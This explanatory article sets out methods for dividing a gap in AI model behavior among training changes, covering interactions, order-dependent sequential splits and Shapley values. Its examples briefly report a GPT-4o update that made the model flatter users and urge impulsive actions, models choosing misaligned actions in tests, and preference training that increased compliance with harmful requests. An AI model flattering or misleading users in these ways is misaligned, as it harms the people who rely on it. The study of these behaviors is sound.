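# Splitting a difference in model behavior among the training changes that produced it

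## What it means to split a difference between two training recipes

Splitting a difference in model behavior means dividing a measured gap between two AI models among the training changes that produced it. Developers rarely change only one thing between releases. They replace part of the data, rewrite the example answers, add a new reward, and then find that the new model does better on some tests and worse on others. Economists have a similar problem when they divide a wage gap among its causes, as do epidemiologists when they divide cancer cases among workplace exposures.

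Suppose a company trains a new chatbot model on different web text and different example answers from its old one, and adds an extra round of reinforcement learning. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong, the old model gives a sycophantic answer to 10 questions in 100 and the new model to 30. The new model is also better at mathematics, so the company wants to keep most of the changes. To decide which to undo, its team asks how much of the 20-point increase each change caused.

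OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case of this kind. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including changes to how user feedback was used, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company restored the previous version within days, which didn't require splitting the difference among the changes but gave up whatever the update had improved.

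### Recipes, factors and the gap

A training recipe is the full set of choices that determine how a developer trains a model: the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights), the settings, and the stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses so that the model learns to follow instructions (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Preference training uses a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind; a common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The open recipe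 in *Olmo 3* (2025) follows this order, with midtraining and an extension to longer texts between pretraining and fine-tuning.

A factor is one difference between two recipes that a developer can switch on or off without changing the others. The reference recipe, which produced the old model in the example, has every factor off. The target recipe, which produced the new model, has every factor on. The gap is the target recipe's measured outcome minus the reference recipe's, which is 20 points in the example.

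Mixed recipes have some factors on and others off. With k factors there are 2^k recipes, including the two ends, where all factors are off or all are on. Three factors therefore give eight recipes, and the company has trained only two of them. The marginal contribution of a factor is the change in outcome when the developer switches it on while a stated set of other factors is already on. Measuring it takes two recipes that differ only in that factor, and with more than one factor, at least one of the two is a mixed recipe. Training a model on a mixed recipe can take a lot of compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor for each of its pretraining runs, with models of 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems.

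Some mixed recipes are public. For Olmo 3, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists two lines of models that went through supervised fine-tuning and a third, RL-Zero, that skips it and applies reinforcement learning directly to the same pretrained model. However, RL-Zero also uses its own reinforcement-learning data, so the missing stage is not the only difference. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky produced a cleaner set by fine-tuning each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, covering all four combinations. Outsiders can do this only when the developer publishes the data and the intermediate models. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that makes Olmo, described how the company Goodfire used that openness to trace a safety regression to preference training, which had made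 the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire could alter the preference data and compare the result with the official model.

### The two-factor case

With two factors, A and B, there are four recipes. The outcome is y₀₀ for the reference recipe, y₁₀ with only A on, y₀₁ with only B on, and y₁₁ for the target recipe. The gap is G = y₁₁ − y₀₀.

The first-in effect of a factor is its marginal contribution when the developer adds it alone to the reference recipe. For A this is y₁₀ − y₀₀. The leave-one-out effect compares the target recipe with the same recipe minus one factor, and for A it is y₁₁ − y₀₁. Machine-learning researchers usually call that comparison an ablation. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of A changes when B is switched on:

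I = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀) = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

The formula is symmetric, so I is also the amount by which the effect of B changes when A is on. Adding up the two first-in effects gives

(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₀₁ − y₀₀) = y₁₀ + y₀₁ − 2y₀₀ = G − I

and adding up the two leave-one-out effects gives

(y₁₁ − y₀₁) + (y₁₁ − y₁₀) = 2y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ = G + I

If I is zero, each factor's first-in effect equals its leave-one-out effect, the two factors' effects sum to the gap, and there is only one sensible split. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, as an example of a well-posed question. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electric force, and the two forces add.

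If I is not zero, the effects in one list sum to the gap plus I, and those in the other sum to the gap minus I. Suppose that only two changes matter in the chatbot example, and that neither raises sycophancy without the other. Then each first-in effect is zero and each leave-one-out effect is 20 points, for a sum of 40. If instead either change alone produces the whole increase, each first-in effect is 20 points and each leave-one-out effect is zero, so a team that removes one change at a time from the new model sees no drop in sycophancy.

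Interactions large enough to reverse a conclusion occur in practice. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained small Olmo models with and without text from the forum 4chan, then measured the toxicity of their output on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after post-training with DPO. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems to the pretraining data and measured how often the model chose the misaligned action from a pair, before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the table, A is the change in pretraining data and B is the post-training. The effects and interactions are calculated from the published scores.

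| Quantity | 4chan text (10% of data): toxicity score | Misalignment documents: % misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| y₀₀, neither | 41.40 | 44.7 |
| y₁₀, data change only | 49.50 | 50.8 |
| y₀₁, post-training only | 38.86 | 34.9 |
| y₁₁, both | 27.45 | 26.9 |
| Gap | −13.95 | −17.8 |
| Interaction | −19.51 | −14.1 |
| First-in effect of data | +8.10 | +6.1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of data | −11.41 | −8.0 |
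| First-in effect of post-training | −2.54 | −9.8 |
| Leave-one-out effect of post-training | −22.05 | −23.9 |

In both studies, the "bad" data made the pretrained model worse but the post-trained model better. Li and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to more toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more easily. A statement such as "the 4chan text raised toxicity by 8 points" is true when the two recipes being compared stop at pretraining, but has the wrong sign when both include post-training.

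### Three meanings of "how much was due to A?"

The question from the chatbot team can mean any of the following:

- What would happen if the developer added A to the old recipe? The answer is the first-in effect, y₁₀ − y₀₀.
- What would happen if the developer took A out of the new recipe? The outcome would fall by the leave-one-out effect, y₁₁ − y₀₁, or rise if that effect is negative.
- What is A's share of the whole gap?

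One comparison shows the effect of adding a change to the old recipe, and another shows the effect of removing it from the new one. A team that wants to repair the new model needs the removal comparison, while a team that wants to carry one improvement back into an older product needs the addition comparison. No single experiment measures a change's share of the difference. Even when all four outcomes are known exactly, someone still has to decide how to divide the interaction between the two changes.

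Weitze (2025) makes this point about causes in general. No single agreed quantity measures how much each cause contributed, so competing methods give contradictory results. In his framework, each cause receives its individual effect plus some share of the effect that the causes produce jointly. For two factors, A receives (y₁₀ − y₀₀) + λI and B receives (y₀₁ − y₀₀) + (1 − λ)I, where λ is any number from 0 to 1. The parts sum to the gap for every λ. In the 4chan experiment, the data's part then runs from +8.10 to −11.41, or from −58 to 82 percent of the gap. Switching the factors on one after another sets λ to 0 or 1, depending on the order, and the Shapley value uses λ = ½.

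Researchers can ask how much each training stage contributed to a behavior but then measure what would change if a stage were removed. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask which stage of a model's development is responsible for its behavior, "and to what extent". They then define a stage's effect as the final model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates but with all the others. Their method estimates this leave-one-out effect without retraining, which makes it useful for deciding which stage to revisit. But the leave-one-out effects of the stages need not add up to the whole difference.

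Epidemiologists face this problem when they attribute disease to several exposures. The population attributable fraction of an exposure is the proportion of disease cases that would not have occurred without it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions for several exposures can sum to more than 100 percent. The fractions can fail to add up even when the exposures don't interact. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, no worker has both of two exposures, and their excess risks simply add. The separate fractions are 16.7 and 37.5 percent, but the two exposures together account for about 44 percent. Each separate calculation leaves the other exposure's cases out of the total, so the two percentages have different denominators.

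### Choices that come before a split

What counts as one factor is partly up to the analyst. "Adding misalignment documents" can describe several different changes. Tice and colleagues trained one version with the documents throughout, and others with them only in midtraining or only in a short final stretch of pretraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the model without the documents chose the misaligned action 34.9 percent of the time. Adding them throughout lowered that rate by 8 points, to 26.9 percent, while adding them only late raised it by about 10 points, to 44.6 and 45.7 percent in the two versions.

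Architectural changes also come in bundles. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tests five changes to a small language model. Turning on mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, also roughly triples the total number of parameters. The measured effect therefore combines routing with added capacity, and no rule for dividing the gap can separate the two afterwards.

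Some factors are hard to switch off separately because one training stage supplies data for another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins largely to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. It also describes a loop in which rewarded outputs enter the data for later fine-tuning and strengthen the habit. Switching off the reward while keeping the old fine-tuning data measures only the reward's direct effect. Regenerating the data without the reward also captures the reward's effect through the data. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, which was a reasonable fix but doesn't show how much each contributed to the habit.

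The analyst must also choose whether to retune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. A rate that suits the reference recipe may suit a mixed recipe badly. If the analyst holds the rate fixed, the measured effect of a factor includes any harm from the mismatch. If the analyst retunes after every switch, the effect is that of the factor together with its best settings, and each recipe needs several runs. Sengupta took a middle course, choosing one peak learning rate for each optimizer, 0.002 for AdamW and 0.016 for Muon, without retuning for each architecture. His comparison of optimizers therefore includes the difference in their rates, while his comparisons of architectures hold the rate fixed within each optimizer.

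Splitting a difference also requires defining the outcome. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update, so the finding that each change looked beneficial by itself came from tests of other things. The sycophancy could have come from an interaction or from several small, unmeasured effects that added up. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In the misalignment experiment, post-training alone lowers the rate by 9.8 points if the post-trained model receives only instructions on how to answer, but by 3.7 points if a system prompt also tells it that it is an AI assistant. The interaction changes from −14.1 to −20.3. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, count a response as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, both out of 100, so a factor that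 makes harmful answers less coherent can lower their count without making the model safer. The presence of an interaction also depends on whether the analyst measures effects as differences or as ratios, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out.

Two runs of the same recipe also differ if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with three seeds and found that some cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to irrelevant wording, were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. This noise is larger for interactions than for single effects. If the four outcomes come from independent runs with the same standard deviation σ, a first-in or leave-one-out effect has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, and the interaction has one of 2σ. Li and colleagues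 pretrained on each data mixture twice. Tice and colleagues could only do one run per recipe, and their standard errors of 1 to 2 points reflect variation across eight prompt formats, not variation between training runs.

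## Adding changes one after another, and why the order alters the answer

In a sequential decomposition, an analyst starts from the reference recipe, switches on one factor at a time until all are on, and credits each factor with the change in outcome that followed when it was switched on. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists this among the basic designs for an ablation study and calls the result a "cumulative-gain decomposition". European insurers, who have to explain each year's profits and losses by source of risk, call the same method a waterfall.

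### An invented example with three factors

Suppose the chatbot team changed the pretraining data (D), the fine-tuning set (F) and the reward used in reinforcement learning (R), and could train all eight recipes. This table gives invented rates of an unwanted behavior, in percent.

| Factors on | None | D | F | R | D, F | D, R | F, R | D, F, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (%) | 10 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 40 | 18 | 34 |

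The gap is 34 − 10 = 24 points. If the team switches on D, then F, then R, the rate goes from 10 to 14, then 16, then 34, so D's share is 4 points, F's is 2 and R's is 18. If the team switches on R, then D, then F, the rate goes from 10 to 20, then 40, then 34, so R's share is 10 points, D's is 20 and F's is −6. Three factors have six possible orders.

| Order of switching on | Share of D | Share of F | Share of R | Sum |
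|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, F, R | 4 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| D, R, F | 4 | −6 | 26 | 24 |
| F, D, R | 4 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| F, R, D | 16 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| R, D, F | 20 | −6 | 10 | 24 |
| R, F, D | 16 | −2 | 10 | 24 |

Depending on the order, the new data account for 4, 16 or 20 points, or between 17 and 83 percent of the gap. The reward accounts for 6, 10, 18 or 26 points, and 26 is more than the whole gap. The fine-tuning set accounts for 2, −2 or −6 points, so even the sign of its share depends on the order. The eight outcomes are exact by assumption, so this variation doesn't come from noise, and more random seeds or a longer test wouldn't reduce it.

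The variation comes from interactions. Switching on D raises the rate by 4 points in the reference recipe but by 20 points when R is already on, so D and R have an interaction of +16. F and R have one of −4, because R adds 10 points without F and 6 with it. D and F have none as long as R is off, which is why the orders D, F, R and F, D, R give the same shares. There is also a three-way interaction: with F on, the interaction between D and R is 12 instead of 16, a difference of −4. The first-in effects and the interactions together rebuild the target recipe's rate:

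10 + (4 + 2 + 10) + (16 − 4 + 0) − 4 = 34

A sequential split credits each interaction entirely to whichever of its factors is added last. The 16 points that D and R produce jointly go to D if the team switches D on after R, and to R if the order is reversed. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, illustrates this with a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A sequential split credits the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went into the cup second.

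The same interactions explain why the two simpler lists of effects don't add up to the gap. The first-in effects are 4 for D, 2 for F and 10 for R. They sum to 16, which is 8 short, because they include no interactions. The leave-one-out effects are 16, −6 and 18, and sum to 28. Each includes every interaction involving its factor, so the sum counts the pairwise interactions twice and the three-way interaction three times: 16 + 2 × 12 − 3 × 4 = 28. This sum is 4 too high, so the two sums aren't equally far from the gap, unlike in the two-factor case.

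### Why the shares always add up

All six rows of the second table sum to 24, and they would do so for any numbers in the middle of the first table. For the order D, F, R the sum is

(14 − 10) + (16 − 14) + (34 − 16) = 34 − 10

Each intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last rates. If someone mistyped the rate for D and F as 26, F's share would rise from 2 to 12 and R's would fall from 18 to 8, but the total would still be 24. An exact total therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the shares are right.

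First-in effects at least leave a visible remainder when factors interact. Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, compare them with the sequential method on twenty years of market data for a ten-year US corporate bond held by a European investor. Three factors change the bond's value: interest rates, credit spreads (the extra yield investors demand for default risk) and the exchange rate. Changing one factor at a time from its starting value left an average of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of the bond's face value unexplained each year. The sequential method left nothing unexplained, but in 2022, with quarterly updates, the exchange rate's share varied by 1.9 points across the six possible orders.

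In a second example from Flaig and Junike, a factor's contribution disappears in one of the two orders. In 2003, a European investor holds US shares and has sold dollars in advance to protect the shares' opening value against a fall in the dollar. The share index rises from 880 to 1,110, the dollar falls from 0.95 to 0.79 euros, and the portfolio gains 181.7 euros. If the analyst changes the exchange rate first, the hedge exactly cancels its effect, so the currency's contribution is zero. If share prices change first, the investor gains 230 dollars that the hedge doesn't cover, and the falling dollar then costs 36.8 euros. An investor who saw only the first calculation might conclude that the portfolio had no currency risk left.

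An effect's sign can change in real data too. Naszodi used census data to divide changes in the share of couples whose partners have equal education between changing preferences and changing numbers of educated men and women. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of preferences is negative on its own but positive when it includes the interaction. For the United States and Portugal, including the interaction made little difference, so analysts have to check the size of the problem in each case.

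### The cost of one path and of all of them

A single path through k factors requires k + 1 trained models: the two ends and k − 1 mixed recipes. Working out all k! orders requires 2^k models, one for each recipe. With three factors, one path takes 4 models and all 6 orders take 8. With ten factors, one path takes 11 models and all 3,628,800 orders take 1,024. A team that trains one path of ten factors has therefore seen one of more than three million possible splits, and can't tell from that path how much the others differ from it.

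### Letting the results choose the order

Instead of fixing the order beforehand, an analyst can let the measurements pick it. Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, did this for solvers, programs that search for solutions to hard logic, optimization and planning problems. An automatic tuner had changed between 20 and 35 settings of each solver from their defaults, and Fawcett and Hoos wanted to know which of the changes mattered. Their procedure, which they call ablation analysis, has four steps:

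1. List the settings that differ between the default and the tuned configuration.
2. Starting from the default, switch each listed setting by itself to its tuned value, and measure the performance of every configuration this produces.
3. Keep the configuration that performs best, and cross its setting off the list.
4. Repeat from the configuration just kept, until the list is empty.

With p settings on the list, this procedure tests up to p(p + 1)/2 configurations. For 25 settings and 1,000 test problems at 30 seconds each, Fawcett and Hoos estimated 112 days of processor time, which they reduced by dropping weak candidates early. A training recipe with ten factors would require 55 trained models besides the reference, more than five times as many as a path with a fixed order.

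In all five test cases, changing between one and four settings was enough to produce more than 95 percent of the improvement. This finding doesn't depend on any rule for dividing credit, because a solver with only those few settings changed runs almost as fast as the fully tuned one. The greedy procedure is good at finding such a short list, but the gain at each step is a much less reliable measure of that setting's share of the gap, because the order favors settings that help immediately when added to the default. When two settings have much the same effect, the one added first gets nearly all the credit.

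Fawcett and Hoos found a clear case of order changing the answer in a planning solver. On the path from the default to the tuned configuration, the first two settings chosen gave 86 percent of the total gain. They also ran the procedure backward, at each step undoing the change whose removal hurt performance least. This pointed to a completely different pair, which gave 88 percent of the gain. On the forward path, that pair came 25th and 26th of 30 and accounted for only about 5 percent of the gain, based on the published running times.

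The order also distorts the credit given to settings that work only in combination. In the pair that came so late, the first setting determines whether the second has any effect. Switching on the first shortened the average running time from 3.387 to 3.381 seconds, and then switching on the second shortened it to 2.047, so the second got almost all the credit for the pair. Fawcett and Hoos propose switching such settings together, which moved them earlier in the path in preliminary experiments.

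In the invented table, choosing the largest increase at each step gives the order R, D, F and makes D's share 20 points. Choosing the lowest rate of the unwanted behavior at each step, which the team would normally consider "best", gives F, D, R and makes D's share 4 points. Agreement between a forward and a backward search is also weaker evidence than it looks. Starting at 34 percent and removing the change that leaves the rate highest at each step gives the same order, R, D, F, even though D's share varies fivefold across the six orders.

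Noise adds a further bias, since the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Fawcett and Hoos dealt with this by remeasuring every configuration on the path on separate test problems. For trained models, the equivalent is to retrain the chosen recipes with new seeds.

### When a sequential split is justified

One good reason to use a particular order is that some changes depend on others. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents design and test machine-learning methods, and gives the example of a new data representation and a new training objective that uses it. The objective may be meaningless without the representation, while the representation may bring no gain by itself. A team testing each change alone would then reject the representation and never test the objective fairly. The system instead compares both changes combined against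 the representation alone, and judges the representation by whether it has the property the objective needs. On 36 research tasks, the system reached a mean score of 0.646, against 0.583 for a simpler agent using the same language model.

Such dependencies rule out some orders but often leave several. If F in the invented example could only be used with D, the three orders with D before F would remain, and D's share would still be either 4 or 20 points. A forced order doesn't make the split fair either. If the objective can't be used without the representation, the representation has to be added first, and if it is useless on its own, a sequential split gives the whole gain to the objective even though both were needed.

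A real order can also come from a project's history. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on the company's experience training small language models, advises teams to test a promising change against the current baseline, add it to the baseline if it works, and test the next change against the new baseline. AI agents now do the same quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements to the training of a small language model. Together, the 20 changes cut a larger model's training time by 11 percent.

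The sequence of gains in a project of this kind accurately records what each change added when the team adopted it, but not what it would have added at another time. A change that failed early might have worked later, and an early success might since have become redundant. Hugging Face therefore suggests testing the changes individually and running a leave-one-out analysis if there is enough compute.

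The objection about order doesn't apply when the question is only about the next step. If the new data are already in the product and the team is deciding whether to add the new reward, the relevant number is 40 − 14 = 26 points, and it doesn't matter what the reward would have done to the old model. Testing each step on top of the earlier ones also exposes interactions that separate tests miss. Before the sycophancy update, OpenAI often tested many minor adjustments independently and then combined them, which measures only first-in effects. The company believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding the adjustments one by one could have shown where the weakening began, if the team had measured sycophancy at each step.

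The order hardly matters if the interactions are small. *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance* (2021) cites a proof by the economist Martin Biewen that all interaction effects are zero if and only if every order gives the same split. A team still has to show that the interactions are small for the outcome it is reporting. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) proposes adding the elements in many random orders and plotting their contributions, which don't depend on the order if the elements are independent. This works better for systems that take little compute to evaluate than for training recipes that each require a new pretraining run.

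Evidence from related problems does not justify a general assumption that changes contribute independently. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) examined the settings of machine-learning algorithms and needed interactions among up to three settings to reproduce most of the behavior, though larger groups added little. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that no single component of a training recipe matched the full recipe's performance, and concludes that interactions need study. That advice is sensible, but the result would be the same if several components each contributed independently.

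### Reporting one path

A report of a single path should give the order and the reason for it, and the team should preferably choose the order before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could attribute 83 percent of the gap to the new data by choosing R, D, F, or 17 percent by putting D first, depending on whether they want to blame the data or defend it.

The report should also give the shares in at least the reverse order. Both orders start and end with the same models, so the reverse order requires only k − 1 more models for k factors, or nine for ten factors. For the first and last factors, the two orders together give both the first-in and the leave-one-out effects. In the invented example, the team might write, "We adopted D, then F, then R, and the rate rose by 4, 2 and 18 points. In the reverse order, the shares are 16 for D, −2 for F and 10 for R." Readers can then see that the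 data's share is uncertain and that the fine-tuning set's effect changes sign with the order.

Some evidence suggests that an order and its reverse make an informative pair. *Structural Decomposition Techniques* (Dietzenbacher and Los, 1998) divided changes in the Dutch economy between 1986 and 1992 in 24 equivalent ways, one for each order of four factors. The results varied widely, but the average of two opposite orders was very close to the average of all 24. The pair doesn't show the full range, however. The orders D, F, R and R, F, D miss D's highest share of 20 points, R's extremes of 6 and 26, and F's lowest share of −6, because F is in the middle both times. With three or more factors, the two orders can also agree even when there are interactions, since interactions of opposite sign can cancel. If the team publishes the measured outcome of every recipe on both paths, and of any other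 mixed recipe it has trained, readers can calculate the alternatives themselves.

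## Shapley values, factorial effects and interaction terms

An analyst who has no reason to prefer one order can average each factor's shares over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in the early 1950s as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. Here the factors correspond to the members and the gap to the gains. Over the six orders in the invented example, the shares average 10.67 points for the new pretraining data (D), −1.33 for the fine-tuning set (F) and 14.67 for the reward (R). These averages are the Shapley values of the three factors, and they sum to the gap of 24 points because the shares in every order do.

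The three values are 44%, −6% and 61% of the gap. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains the method to economists and warns that such percentages can mislead when some contributions are negative. Here, D and R together account for more than the whole gap.

### Two ways to calculate the values

The team doesn't have to list the orders. Write y(S) for the outcome of the recipe in which only the factors in the set S are on, and |S| for the number of factors in S. With k factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

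φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (k − 1 − |S|)! / k! ] × [ y(S and i) − y(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution when the factors in S are already on. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those factors come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the earlier factors, (k − 1 − |S|)! ways to arrange the later ones, and k! orders in all. With three factors, the weight is 1/3 when neither of the other two is on, 1/6 for each of the two cases with one of them on, and 1/3 when both are on. D adds 4 points to the reference recipe, 4 when F is on, 20 when R is on and 16 when both are on, so its Shapley value is

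(1/3 × 4) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 20) + (1/3 × 16) = 10.67

Another method measures the first-in effects and the interactions relative to the reference recipe, then divides each interaction equally among the factors involved.

| Term | Size | To D | To F | To R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 4 | 4 | | |
| F alone | 2 | | 2 | |
| R alone | 10 | | | 10 |
| D and F | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| D and R | 16 | 8 | | 8 |
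| F and R | −4 | | −2 | −2 |
| D, F and R | −4 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Total | 24 | 10.67 | −1.33 | 14.67 |

The two methods agree because a sequential split assigns each interaction to whichever of its factors comes last. In a random order, each of an interaction's *a* factors is equally likely to come last, so on average each receives 1/*a* of the interaction.

Climate scientists run a model with some influences, such as carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation, switched on and others off, and divide the resulting warming among them. They have done this both by averaging over the orders in which the influences are switched on and by sharing interactions equally. In 2021, a group of them found that the two methods gave identical results for up to four influences and conjectured that they always do. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient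 sampling*, proved the conjecture by showing that both methods compute the Shapley value.

### The axioms behind equal sharing

Shapley's argument for his rule was that no other rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. The usual modern list has four:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the gap.
- Null factor: a factor that never changes the outcome, whatever else is on, gets a share of zero.
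- Symmetry: two factors that would have the same effect in every recipe get equal shares.
- Linearity: if the outcome is a weighted sum of two measurements, each factor's share is the same weighted sum of its shares for the two measurements.

Shapley listed three axioms because he combined efficiency and the null-factor condition, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. Linearity means, for example, that if the team averages the scores of two sycophancy tests, D's share of the change in the average is the average of its shares on the two tests.

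Equal sharing follows from the axioms in a few steps. The gap is a sum of first-in effects and interactions, so linearity lets the analyst divide each term separately and add the results. One of these terms is the 16 points that appear only when D and R are both on. F plays no part in this term and gets none of it, so by efficiency D and R must share all 16 points. Exchanging D and R would leave the term unchanged, so by symmetry each gets 8.

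The other rules each break one of the axioms. A sequential split breaks symmetry because it treats earlier and later factors differently. First-in and leave-one-out effects break efficiency. A third rule starts from the first-in effects, which sum to 16 in the example, and distributes the remaining 8 points in proportion to them, giving 6 points to D, 3 to F and 15 to R. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-factor condition but breaks linearity. It also credits F with raising the rate by 3 points, although F lowers the rate in both recipes that already include the new reward. The rule is undefined when no factor has an effect by itself.

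Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify on grounds of fairness. Audoly and colleagues call it "a useful closure requirement". Several rules satisfy the other three axioms, so someone who doesn't accept linearity can choose among them.

### Main effects and the Banzhaf value

Statisticians who design experiments usually summarize a table of this kind with main effects. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the definition to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who worked on agricultural experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. The main effect of D is the average rate in the four recipes with D on minus the average rate in the four with D off:

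(14 + 16 + 40 + 34)/4 − (10 + 12 + 20 + 18)/4 = 26 − 15 = 11

The same calculation gives a main effect of −1 for F and 15 for R. The three main effects sum to 25, one point more than the gap.

The missing point is the three-way effect. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines every factorial effect as the average of one half of the outcomes minus the average of the other half. For the two-way effect of D and R, one half contains the recipes in which D and R are both on or both off, and the other half contains the rest. For the three-way effect, one half contains the recipes with one or three factors on, and the other those with none or two:

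(14 + 12 + 20 + 34)/4 − (10 + 16 + 40 + 18)/4 = 20 − 21 = −1

The two-way effects are −1 for D and F, 7 for D and R, and −3 for F and R. They are smaller than the interactions in the earlier table partly because factorial effects use a different scale. Yates halved the two-way interaction to give it the same precision as a main effect.

The reference and target recipes are opposite corners of the table. For any two-way effect, both corners fall in the same half of the outcomes, since the two factors are either both off or both on. A two-way effect therefore moves both corners by the same amount and cancels out of the gap. For the three-way effect, the corners fall in different halves, so it remains:

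11 − 1 + 15 − 1 = 24

With more factors, all effects that involve an odd number of factors contribute to the gap, and the rest cancel. With two factors, there is no three-way effect, so the main effects sum to the gap and equal the Shapley values.

The main effect, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, is the unweighted average of a factor's marginal contributions over all combinations of the other factors. For D, that is the average of 4, 4, 20 and 16. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) shows that the Banzhaf value assigns each factor in an interaction among *a* factors 1/2^(*a*−1) of that interaction. The two factors in a pairwise interaction get half each, as with the Shapley value. The three factors in a three-way interaction get a quarter each, which leaves a quarter unassigned. In the example, the three-way interaction is −4, so −1 is unassigned and the main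 effects sum to one point too many.

The two rules differ in how much weight they give each background. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) describes the Banzhaf value as the case in which each of the other players is present with probability one half, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. For the Shapley value, a formula in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) averages over every possible probability from 0 to 1. Suppose each of the other two factors is on with probability p. The expected effect of switching on D is then

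4 + 16p − 4p²

At p = 0 this is the first-in effect, 4, and at p = 1 it is the leave-one-out effect, 16. At p = ½ it is the main effect, 11. Its average over all p is the Shapley value, 10.67.

The difference is small with three factors but can matter with ten. With ten, the Shapley value of a factor gives a weight of 1/10 each to its first-in effect and its leave-one-out effect. The main effect gives each a weight of 1/512, because it averages equally over all 512 backgrounds. Nearly half of those backgrounds have four or five of the other nine changes on, and a company that intends to release something close to the target recipe has little interest in such half-changed recipes.

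Fisher thought it was an advantage to vary the other ingredients too, because the conclusion then has "a wider inductive basis" than one from an experiment that holds them constant. This is a good argument when nobody knows which recipe will come next, but it is weaker when the question is about two particular recipes.

A main effect can also be used to estimate a first-in effect if there is no interaction. Walwyn and colleagues give the example of ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Its investigators wanted to know how much the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase helped patients who took no aspirin. They assumed that the two drugs didn't interact, so they could also use data from the patients who took aspirin, which made the estimate more precise. If the two drugs had interacted substantially, the same calculation would have given the average of streptokinase's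 effects with and without aspirin.

This gain in precision applies to trained models too. If each outcome in the eight-recipe table has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a single marginal contribution has a standard error of 1.41σ. The standard error of a main effect is only 0.71σ, because it uses all eight outcomes, and that of a Shapley value is 0.75σ.

### Equal shares are a convention

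Each marginal contribution in the Shapley formula is the causal effect of switching on one factor while the others stay as they are. The weights on these effects are a choice, which *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) makes explicit by defining general factorial effects as weighted averages of the effects in each background. For instance, if the company has already decided to keep the new reward, only backgrounds with R on are relevant, and D's average effect in those is 18 points.

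Removing either D or R eliminates all 16 points that they produce together, so no experiment could show that D caused exactly 8 of them. Audoly and colleagues work through a formula in which one input has an effect only when a second is present, while the second also has an effect of its own. The Shapley value assigns half of their joint effect to each input, so the first input gets credit even though it has no effect alone.

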